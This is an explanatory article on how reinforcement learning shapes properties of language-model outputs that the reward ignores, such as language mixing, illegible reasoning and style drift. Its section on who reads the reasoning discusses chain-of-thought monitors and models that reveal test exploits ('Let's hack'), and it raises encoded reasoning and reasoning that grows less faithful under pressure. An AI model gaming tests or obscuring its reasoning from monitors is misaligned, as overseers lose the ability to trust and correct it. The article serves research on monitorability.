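# Output properties a reward function is indifferent to and how training sets them

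## What it means for a reward to ignore a property

In reinforcement learning, a program makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely to recur. Developers of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a vast amount of human writing. The reward function is the rule that sets the scores, and it rarely covers everything about an output. A reward function that checks only the final answer to a maths problem ignores what language the working is in, whether a person could follow it, and how well it reads. These properties can still change during training, and researchers disagree about why.

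### How training changes the model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and so, piece by piece, to every possible output. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Reinforcement learning changes its probabilities. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert summarizes the procedure as sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating this with the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times.

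When a program can check the answers, the procedure is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first models to use it successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed. One of his examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short script extracts the final number from the model's output and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. Before giving that number, a model of this type writes out its working, called a chain of thought. The script ignores this text, which can run to thousands of words on a hard problem.

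Suppose a model produces three solutions. One lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 in plain English and adds them up. Another begins in English, switches to Chinese after the 7 and returns to English for the total. The third reads something like "primes ok ok, 17 hat 19, carry the the, sum sum". All three end in 77 and earn a reward of 1.

How training uses these rewards depends on the algorithm. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a separate model to estimate the expected reward. If a fourth solution leaves out the 2 and gets 75, the average reward is 0.75, so each correct solution is 0.25 above it and the wrong one is 0.75 below. Training then gives the English, the mixture and the gibberish the same credit and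 makes all three more likely. Without the wrong solution, the average would be 1, every difference would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question. Because the credit applies to the whole solution, the stray "hat" in the gibberish becomes more likely along with the 77.

Many set-ups add a restraint. Developers keep a copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and subtract from the reward a charge for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is Kullback-Leibler divergence, hence the name KL penalty, and training then tries to raise

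reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where λ sets how expensive movement is. The charge falls on text that the policy produces much more readily than the reference model would, so a policy that takes to writing gibberish pays more than one that stays with English, even though both earn 1 on the problem. The penalty therefore pulls towards ordinary English where the reward does not.

The penalty is also going out of use. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that many recipes for reasoning models left it out, that GLM-5's developers dropped it to speed up learning, and that Moonshot now trains its Kimi models without it. When his own group trained agents to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group set it to zero.

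### Ignored, coupled, or favoured by accident

A property of the output is reward-indifferent if changing it, while the scored part stays fixed, doesn't change the reward. In the prime-number problem, the scored part is the final number, so language, readability and tone are all reward-indifferent. The idea dates back to at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* pointed out that an objective covering one aspect of an agent's surroundings may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects", and warned that the agent might then cause major disruption to gain even a tiny advantage on its task.

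That tiny advantage matters a great deal. Some unscored features alter the model's chance of success, and these are coupled properties. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the probability of a correct answer to a prompt x as a sum over every chain of thought z that the model might produce:

P(correct | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(correct | x, z).

The reward depends only on the answer, but the last factor depends on z. If this model reached 77 more often when working in Chinese than in English, Chinese would be overrepresented among the rewarded samples, and training would tend to increase it even though the reward doesn't score language. A coupled property like this still meets the definition of indifference, because a finished solution gets the same reward in either language, and the coupling affects how often the solution is right.

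On hard problems, whether a model writes out some working is clearly coupled to the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it has to write something down, so a long calculation must pass through the text. It is much less clear whether that text has to be readable. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots could replace a written-out chain of thought. This shows that readable words are dispensable in at least one set-up, but it doesn't show that they have no effect in a model that has learned to reason with them.

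A reward may also score a property without its designers noticing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Investigators compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with those words higher. The habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward did not apply. So a reward in one setting can change a property in another setting where nothing scores it.

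OpenAI's comparison is half of a general test. The first step is to change the property while holding the task and the answer fixed. If the score changes, the reward favours or penalises the property. If it doesn't, the second step is to force the model to show the property, or forbid it, and measure whether the model succeeds more or less often. If the success rate changes, the property is coupled to success.

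An unwanted property that fails both tests should, at least in principle, be removable without losing reward. Removing a coupled property that helps means losing some reward, unless the model can find another way to succeed equally well. If the reward function accidentally favours a property, the remedy is to correct the reward function, though the correction can come late. OpenAI found the cause of one such property after GPT-5.5 had already started training, and resorted to adding an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool.

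### Who reads the reasoning

Most of the evidence concerns language mixing, illegible reasoning and drifting style. In language mixing, a model switches languages while reasoning or reasons in a language other than the prompt's, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did with English and Chinese. Reasoning is illegible when a given reader, human or model, can't follow it. Some illegible text may still help the model that wrote it, which researchers call encoded reasoning, and nobody can tell it from noise just by looking. Style drifts when a model develops verbal tics and private vocabulary, in its answers as well as its reasoning. Many such changes are called language drift, a movement away from ordinary human language. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing always counts as language drift, since bilingual people switch languages too.

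Ordinary users mostly encounter the drift in style. People online call this style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge. The style irritates enough people that some have built translators for it or written instructions requiring models to use a simplified technical English.

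Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue for automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have sometimes said so in their reasoning, with phrases like "Let's hack". The reasoning is informative partly because the reward ignores it, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to make it look innocent. The drawback is that training also puts no direct pressure on the model to keep it readable. A developer who starts scoring the chain of thought for legibility may get tidier text that reflects the model's decisions less faithfully, a risk that Korbak and colleagues raise about direct supervision of reasoning in general.

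They hope reasoning will stay legible for now because models learn from human text to use words roughly as people do, and so far that habit has mostly carried over into their reasoning. Checking whether it lasts requires measuring legibility. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a capable language model grade it, which costs little to run. The paper also notes that an AI monitor might follow reasoning that people cannot, so one reader's grade may not hold for another.

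### The negotiating agents of 2017

The best-known early case is *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which pairs of agents had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each agent had private values for the items, which added up to 10 for the whole pool. At the end, each agent stated its version of the deal. If the statements conflicted or there was no deal, both agents received a reward of 0. Otherwise, each agent's reward was the value of its share, regardless of how the messages were worded.

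The agents first learned to imitate people from 5,808 negotiations between paid online workers. This made them fluent but too ready to compromise, so the team turned to reinforcement learning. An agent bargained with a partner, and the team used the score of the final deal to adjust the probability of every word the agent had produced. When both partners learned at once, their language drifted away from English. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduces a transcript, first printed in The Atlantic, in which an agent called Bob offers "i can i i everything else" and another called Alice replies with the line in the post's title, repeating "to me" several more times. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that "there was no reward to sticking to English language," which the fact-checking site Snopes later quoted.

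Lewis told Snopes that the team changed the training because it wanted bots that could talk to people. He denied newspaper reports that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm, saying there had been no panic and no shutdown.

The bots may have drifted into gibberish because it helped them negotiate, or only because the reward did not depend on their using English. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, calls the private language the most efficient way for one bot to negotiate with another, and Batra suggested that repeating a word five times might mean five copies of an item. The evidence for a working code is weak. In the transcript, Alice says nearly the same thing six times without visible progress, and Facebook told The Atlantic only that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal. Lewis and colleagues give no scores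 for the runs in which both agents learned. Their paper supports the more modest claim that the agents did not keep to English when they were rewarded only for the deal.

They used two remedies, neither of which changed the reward. First, they froze the partner as the imitator of humans it had been at the start. This probably made intelligible English a coupled property, since a partner that could no longer adapt was unlikely to respond well to messages unlike anything in its training. Second, they made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates, which trained the wording directly.

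With both in place, the learner averaged 7.1 points against the imitation agent's 4.2. When two imitation agents played each other, they scored 5.4 and 5.5. The learner's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts what people actually wrote, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that even this small rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. Against human partners the learner did no better than the imitation agent (4.3 points to 4.7), largely because people walked away from an opponent that kept repeating its demands. The published results don't show whether the agents would have scored even higher with no pull towards English.

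A chain of thought resembles the version of this experiment that went wrong, in which both of Facebook's agents learned. The same model writes the reasoning and uses it, so training changes writer and reader together. The comparison is limited because Facebook's agents were small networks that learned all their English from a few thousand short dialogues, while a modern model starts reinforcement learning with habits formed on a vast amount of human text.

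### Where evidence can come from

How long such habits last is partly a mathematical question. A proof can establish what a reward permits, such as whether a policy that writes gibberish can earn as much as one that writes English, or whether a limit on drift must lower the best attainable score. Showing which of the permitted policies training will reach requires further assumptions about the algorithm.

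Training experiments give more direct evidence of causes, because a researcher can run the same training twice with one thing changed, such as an added reward for staying in the prompt's language, and measure both the effect and what it makes worse. Academic groups mostly do this with small models on narrow tasks, so the results may not hold for a leading commercial model.

Anyone with access to a released model's reasoning can count the odd words in it, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. Outsiders also seldom know the full training recipe, so they may be able to document that a model's language has become strange but unable to say which part of training caused it. OpenAI could trace the cause of the goblins because it had the reward signals to audit.

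## What theory says a reward leaves undetermined

Neither a reward function nor a model's writing fully determines the other. Researchers have studied the step from behaviour to reward for longer, because they hoped machines could learn goals by watching people. Reward identifiability is the question of how far data or behaviour determine a reward function, and which differences between reward functions they can't reveal. The step from reward to behaviour matters more for output properties that don't affect the reward, but the two problems share much of their mathematics.

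### Working back from behaviour to reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, who first formalised how to infer a reward from an agent's actions and acknowledged that many rewards fit the same actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) catalogued these ambiguities more fully in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In their setting, an agent moves between states, and each step earns a reward that depends on the state it left, the action it took and the state it reached. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. For each kind of data, they asked which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged, however much of it was collected.

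One such change is potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), with zero for finished states, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a finished output the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(prompt). Every possible answer to the prompt gains or loses the same amount, so the best answer is still the best.

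Redistribution over next states shifts reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average fixed. For example, if a coding agent runs a test that passes half the time, a reward of 1 for either result has the same average as 2 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This matters for agents whose tools respond unpredictably. It is impossible when a model is only writing text, because adding a given token always leads to the same next state.

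The loosest group, optimality-preserving changes, includes any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. Formally, there must be a function Ψ such that the average of R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) is at most Ψ(s), with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Such a change can make a slightly suboptimal action far worse, or a very bad action only slightly suboptimal, as long as the action stays suboptimal.

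Skalse and colleagues prove what each source of data leaves open:

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| A policy that uses every optimal action | Optimality-preserving changes |
| A noisy policy that takes better actions more often | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with one shared value of Φ for all starting states, and any change to steps the agent can't reach |
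| Noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments | Only changes to impossible steps |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. A judge who never errs shows only which of two options is better. If a judge errs more often when the options are close in value, the error rate also shows how much better one is. Working this out requires knowing exactly how the error rate depends on the difference in value, which nobody knows for human judges.

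Ambiguity can be harmless until the reward is used in a new setting. When the coding agent's test passes half the time, a reward of 1 regardless of the result has the same average as a reward of 2 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the test now passes 90% of the time, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 1.8. Skalse and colleagues show that redistributing a learned reward across outcomes in this way can give it any average value wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

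### Why preferences leave one constant per prompt

Developers often train a reward function on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The usual statistical model, called Bradley–Terry, assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the rewards appears. Rewards of 3 and 1 predict that people will pick the better answer 88% of the time, and so do rewards of 103 and 101. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by some f(x), a quantity that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. This is the −Φ(prompt) left over from potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues get a single shared constant because their comparisons can pit trajectories from different starting points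 against each other, whereas people rating a language model rarely compare an answer about primes with an answer about gardening.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy under a KL penalty, so the missing constant does not harm training. Preference data can also still show whether people care about a property. If people chose the mixed-language solution over the plain English one exactly half the time, all else equal, we could infer that the difference in reward is zero. But this requires pairs that differ in language. Without such pairs, the data do not determine how a fitted reward should treat language, and the result depends on the fitting procedure.

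Inference about the reward from a finished model is weaker still. The first row of the table assumes a policy that uses every optimal action, so any action it never takes must be worse. A trained model may not use every optimal action. If it always reasons in English, its reward may have favoured English, or it may have settled on one of several equally good options. Likewise, a model that mixes languages may not have had a reward that favoured mixing.

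### From a reward to a crowd of equally good policies

In the prime-number problem, a policy that always writes the plain English solution has an expected reward of 1, as does a policy that always writes the gibberish ending in 77, or any mix of the two. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the general case for rewards of 0 or 1. Every policy that produces only correct outputs has the same maximum expected reward, and there are infinitely many such policies whenever a prompt has more than one correct output. These policies can differ in every property the reward ignores, and Sullivan and Koller prove that the policies' reasoning can be arbitrarily far from human language.

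Ties in reward also make behaviour fragile. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a small change in the reward changes the best attainable value only a little, but can change the best policy completely. If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make one of them strictly better. Xu's example is a question that a model could answer equally well in free text or in a structured data format. A tiny bonus for the structured format makes it the only optimal choice, and the model's behaviour may "snap" to it. An unintended bonus can have the same effect. If creature words did not lower the reward elsewhere, OpenAI's reward for a nerdy style would have needed to favour goblins only slightly.

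### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty breaks the ties in a predictable way. Fix a prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to output y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and β for the price of movement (the λ of the earlier formula, which most of these papers call β). Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

with the probabilities adding up to 1. Attach a Lagrange multiplier μ to that constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y) and set the result to zero:

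r(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + μ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so this is the only optimum. The optimal policy is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) credits the formula to Todorov and Kappen's work on control theory in the 2000s, and says the language-model literature largely rediscovered their results.

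For two outputs with the same reward, the exponential factor and Z both cancel:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂).

If the reference model was nine times as likely to write one correct solution as another, the optimal policy is also nine times as likely to write it. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the corresponding statement for a basic reinforcement learning algorithm with a KL penalty, if training converges.

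Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z, where the last term is again constant for each prompt. Someone who had both models, and knew that training had reached this optimum, could calculate the difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt. If the reward ignored a property, two answers that differed only in that property would have the same probability ratio in both models.

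### A worked example

Suppose that on some prompt 10% of the reference model's outputs mix languages and 90% are in plain English, and that both kinds are correct 40% of the time. Correct outputs have a reward of 1, so their probability grows by a factor of e^(1/β) relative to wrong ones. Because both kinds contain the same proportion of correct outputs, the mixed share stays at 10% for every value of β.

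Now let mixed outputs succeed 50% of the time, which makes mixing a coupled property. With w = e^(1/β), the mixed share at the optimum is

0.1(0.5w + 0.5) / [0.1(0.5w + 0.5) + 0.9(0.4w + 0.6)].

At β = 1 this comes to 10.9%. As β shrinks, the share rises towards a limit of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.36), or 12.2%. This is the mixed share of the reference model's correct outputs, since 5 of every 100 outputs are mixed and correct and 36 are plain and correct. Dymetman proves that, in general, as β goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct outputs, which he calls the filtered model.

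So coupling has a limited effect here. If mixed outputs were always correct and plain ones were correct 40% of the time, the mixed share would rise from 10% to no more than 21.7%. To reach half of all outputs from the same start, mixed outputs would have to be correct nine times as often as plain ones. Resetting the reference model partway through doesn't raise the limit on a given prompt, because each round only multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor. If a habit grows from a tenth of a model's outputs to most of them, the cause is probably something this calculation leaves out.

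### What the exact case leaves out

The calculation treats each prompt as a separate problem with its own freely adjustable probabilities. A real model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so a habit learned on one spreads to others. In the example, training multiplies the odds of mixing by up to 1.25 (50% divided by 40%). If the habit carries over fully to fresh prompts with the same success rates, and nothing pulls the model back to where it began, training on those prompts can multiply the odds by 1.25 again. After ten rounds at that rate the share passes one half, although no single round exceeds the ceiling. These assumptions are idealised, and how fully habits carry over has to be measured, but the example shows how a modest advantage could compound.

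The formula also assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy. Dymetman built a tiny case in which it can't. The outputs are strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string is correct if its first and last symbols match, whatever the middle one is. The model, however, sees only the previous symbol when it picks the next. It can succeed every time by always starting and ending with the same fixed symbol, but if its first symbol varies, the middle one has to carry that information to the end. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. The six other correct strings had almost none, though they would have about half the probability in the filtered model. When the first symbol varies, the middle one acts as a very small chain of thought, because it doesn't affect the reward directly but a model that sees only one symbol back can't reliably succeed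 without it.

At β = 0.1 the model went further and put 97% on 000 alone. Coupling doesn't explain that step, because copying works equally well from any first symbol and a policy spread over all three strings would have had a smaller KL penalty. The optimiser seems to have got stuck at a suboptimal policy. Dymetman reports a similar collapse at low β in a version where the model could represent the filtered model exactly, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues more broadly that the usual KL penalty fails to stop models collapsing onto a few solution strategies. Training may therefore not reach the KL-penalised optimum, which keeps tied outputs in their original proportions.

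The example also uses exact averages. Real training estimates them from a few sampled outputs per prompt, so a tied property can drift by chance, as some of the experiments on training algorithms below show. The formula also doesn't apply when developers drop the penalty (β = 0). An extremely small β still singles out the filtered model, but at β = 0 all correct policies tie, and which one training reaches depends on the algorithm.

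### When removing a property is free

Suppose a developer adds a penalty for an unwanted property, such as language mixing. Let u(y) be 1 if output y has the property and 0 otherwise. The penalty changes the reward from r to r − c·u, where c is any positive number. Let R(x) be the highest value of r available on prompt x, and assume that every prompt has at least one output that earns R(x) and lacks the property.

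The penalty only subtracts, and the clean top-reward output still earns R(x), so the highest attainable reward on each prompt remains R(x). An output with the property earns at most R(x) − c, and a clean output that falls short of the top reward also earns less than R(x). An optimal policy under the penalised reward therefore never shows the property and still earns the full original reward.

Xu proves a closely related tie-breaking result and applies it to length. Among equally accurate solutions, a length penalty leaves only the shortest as optimal. Sullivan and Koller's proof that capping language drift caps reward does not contradict these results, because their measure of drift counts changes in the answer as well as in the reasoning.

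The assumption that some policy reaches the top reward without the property is easy to satisfy on paper. For the primes, a policy can output just "77". A policy that printed the right answer to every problem would need no reasoning in any language, but a real model can't do that on hard problems. The proof still applies to a real model if its network can represent some other policy that reaches the top reward without the property. Measurements seem likely to find that this holds more often than not for language mixing in a large model, but the theorem can't show this.

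Under a KL penalty, removing a property adds a penalty that depends on how common the property was. Let q be its share of the reference model's outputs. The way to remove it with the smallest KL divergence is to delete those outputs and scale up the rest by 1/(1 − q). Every remaining output then has ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −ln(1 − q), so the KL divergence, which is the average of this log ratio, is also −ln(1 − q). This is 0.105 for a property in 10% of outputs and 2.3 for one in 90%. By the same formula, going from 40% correct to always correct requires a divergence of 0.92, so removing the rare property requires much less divergence than learning the task, while removing the common one requires more.

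These penalties are for a whole output and must be multiplied by β before they can be compared with reward. At β = 0.01, even the penalty for removing the 90% habit is only 0.023 times the reward for a correct answer.

The KL penalty also makes the abrupt change Xu describes gradual. In the example where mixed and plain outputs succeed equally often, a penalty c on mixing multiplies the odds of mixing by e^(−c/β). With β at 0.1, a penalty of 0.01 lowers the mixed share from 10% to only 9.1%, a penalty of 0.1 lowers it to 3.9%, and a penalty of 0.5 nearly eliminates it. Accuracy stays the same throughout because both kinds of output are equally likely to be correct.

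If mixed outputs succeed 50% of the time, banning them completely lowers accuracy at β = 1, where the optimal policy is right 65.4% of the time without the ban and 64.4% with it. At β = 0.2 both figures are 99.0%, because the policy can move far enough from the reference model to be right almost always in English alone.

### What a measured cost can mean

Experiments do sometimes find that suppressing an ignored property lowers the score. Given the free-removal result, there are several possible reasons:

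- The property is coupled to success, and the model has no equally good way to do without it. Here the cost is real and should persist however long training runs.
- Training stopped too early. A penalty takes credit away from correct answers that show the property, and if those are most of the correct answers the model can find at first, it has little left to learn from. A longer run should close the gap.
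- The penalty hits something useful as well. A program that scores how much of a text is in English might also mark down formulas, variable names or a quotation that the solution needs. The developer would then be measuring the cost of losing those. A more precise penalty, or a check on which outputs it marks down, would help to tell.
- The difference is noise. A model that gets half of a 500-question test right has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points from the choice of questions alone, and repeated training runs add their own variation.

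A single pair of runs, one with the penalty and one without, can't separate these. Coupling in particular needs the forcing test described earlier.

### When ignored things go to extremes

A well-known result seems to show that optimisation can determine even the properties a reward omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with L attributes, all of which a person values. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. Limited resources impose a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C strictly increases with every attribute, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum.

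The proof is by contradiction. If an attribute that the robot's objective omits were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective includes. This would raise its score, so the robot could not have finished optimising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content and affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person values the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split puts each at 5, for a total of 20. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, maximizing it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero. The total drops to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit.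 One of them is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

This result differs from free removal because it requires a constraint that rises strictly with every attribute, so more of any omitted good always leaves less room for the scored ones. Free removal instead requires that some output have both the top reward and the omitted good. Writing in English trades off against accuracy only if it uses up something that accuracy needs.

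A reward could work against legibility or be indifferent to it. Suppose a model may write at most 8,000 tokens and each extra token of calculation makes success a little more likely. A sentence that only helps a reader follow along takes space from the calculation, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument implies that training will remove such sentences. A length penalty would have a similar effect. Without a limit or a penalty, or on problems that the model already solves with tokens to spare, the reward gives no reason to drop the sentence. Even with a limit or a penalty, the reward gives no reason to prefer one of two languages that take equal space and work equally well.

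Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, which is to hold the attributes missing from the objective at their starting values, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. A KL penalty is a loose version of this, as it discourages change in everything without requiring a list of what matters. Adding the missing attributes to the objective may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends their model to agents trained to care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which optimising the agent's version of those values can still end in catastrophe.

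## Proofs about language drift and their test on small models

In October 2026 Sullivan and Koller, of Saarland University, applied this kind of theory to language drift. They proved three theorems about how far a model's writing can move from human language, then trained small models to see when this happens. They conclude that developers who want to keep using RLVR to extend what models can do will have to accept more and more drift. The first two theorems are only loosely connected to real training, and the third depends heavily on how Sullivan and Koller measure drift.

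### Drift between communicating agents

Earlier work on pairs of agents had found that the word "drift" covers several kinds of change. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. Both agents earned a reward when the listener chose correctly. A speaker that started without English and learned alongside its listener reached 98% success with that listener on the harder pairs of pictures, but 50%, which is chance, with human listeners.

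Another speaker first learned English from picture captions, and people who heard its messages chose correctly 78% of the time. Training it further on the reward alone brought its success with its partner to 82%, but its success with people fell to 62%. One of its messages began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. When the training included a KL penalty for diverging from the caption-trained model, the partner chose correctly 79% of the time and people 69%.

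Lazaridou and colleagues call the loss of grammar structural drift. In semantic drift, words change their meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind to notice, because the sentence is fluent and true but the two agents have given it an extra meaning. To isolate pragmatic drift, the team restricted a speaker to human-written captions. In one test it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and its partner still picked the right one. When training could also adjust both agents' vision networks, the partner succeeded 96% of the time, while people succeeded 88% of the time. A chain of thought could drift in the same way, reading as plain English while the model takes something else from it.

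### Drift as a distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller reduce all of this to one number. Let P_HL(z, y | x) be the probability that human language gives to reasoning z and answer y on prompt x, and let π(z, y | x) be the model's probability. The model's language drift is

LD(π) = E_x [ Σ P_HL(z, y | x) ln( P_HL(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ],

the expected KL divergence from human language to the model, where the average E_x runs over prompts that people would write. Nobody can compute P_HL. The proofs only need it to exist and to give every possible output, however odd, some probability.

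The order of the two distributions determines which text a divergence averages over. The KL penalty averages over text the model writes, while Sullivan and Koller's measure averages over text people write and grows when the model stops producing some of it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that a divergence taken in this second order becomes large when the model gives too little probability to something the target distribution would produce.

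This leads to some odd scores. A model that writes gibberish 99% of the time and otherwise writes exactly as people do has a drift of at most ln 100, or about 4.6, because it gives every human text at least a hundredth of the probability it has in human writing. A model that always writes the same flawless English solution has infinite drift, because it never writes any other human text.

### What the two kinds of training permit

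According to the first theorem, drift under RLVR has no upper limit. Sullivan and Koller define a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. For each prompt, they take the reasoning that people would be least likely to write and attach the right answer to it. They then construct a sequence of models that shifts more and more probability from the starting model's outputs to this one. The reward never falls because the new output always ends in the right answer, and the drift grows without limit.

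Under the second theorem, drift in supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit. Here a run is a sequence of models whose cross-entropy, a measure of how badly they predict the example texts, never rises. Cross-entropy would become infinite if a model gave zero probability to any text in the training distribution, and Sullivan and Koller assume that this distribution gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. So no text's probability can fall below a certain floor, and the drift can't exceed a number that depends on the dataset and the starting model.

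That number can be very large, since the theorem guarantees only that the drift is finite. For example, fine-tuning on gibberish produces gibberish. Real datasets contain just one or a few solutions per problem. A model that memorised those and ruled out everything else would drift without limit, but the theorem excludes this case by treating the dataset as a sample from a much broader distribution.

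### Whether a cap on drift must cap reward

The third theorem would matter most to developers. Sullivan and Koller prove that for any finite cap on drift, some looser finite cap allows a higher expected reward. A model with the highest possible reward always gives the right answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, which this ideal model never writes, so its drift is infinite. The best model under a finite cap must therefore have a lower reward than the ideal one, and blending in a little of the ideal model raises that reward. The blend's drift is still finite, but it must exceed the cap because the capped model was already the best within it.

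Nothing in this argument concerns how the reasoning reads. The proof works even if every chain of thought is one token long. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time. A model writes the same right solutions as people, in the same proportions, and the same wrong ones, but it is wrong with a smaller probability ε. Its drift is

0.9 ln(0.9/(1 − ε)) + 0.1 ln(0.1/ε),

and no model with that error rate can have less. An error rate of 1% requires a drift of 0.14, and an error rate of one in a million requires 1.06. Each further tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.23, so the drift has no limit as the model approaches certainty, although a person might have written every word of its reasoning. By this standard, a pupil who stops making mistakes is drifting away from human language.

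A cap on drift can also reduce accuracy very little. Capping this model's drift at 1 would force only about two errors per million attempts.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They agree that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift. When people struggle with a problem, most of their attempts contain faulty reasoning and a wrong answer. If a model keeps the faulty reasoning but follows it with right answers, they argue, the reasoning no longer means what it did. This is a fair worry, because such a model would either be using words in a private sense, as in "Mike has a hat", or be getting its answers without using the written reasoning.

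But a model can also improve by writing more of the sound reasoning that people rarely produce. Suppose people solve a problem once in a million attempts, and a model solves it 99% of the time using the same words as those rare human solutions. Its drift is 4.6, which is also the most that the model writing 99% gibberish could have. Anyone who can follow the human solutions could also follow this model's reasoning.

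The result also fails to hold if the divergence is computed in the other direction, as it is in the KL penalty. Removing the 10% of human solutions that are wrong then takes a divergence of only 0.105, the same as removing any property found in a tenth of outputs, so a cap at that level would not reduce reward. Sullivan and Koller justify their direction by analogy with *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which uses it to predict how much a model forgets its earlier skills. In a small image-classification task, that direction predicted forgetting slightly better than the reverse did. This supports using it to predict forgetting, but doesn't show that it measures readability well.

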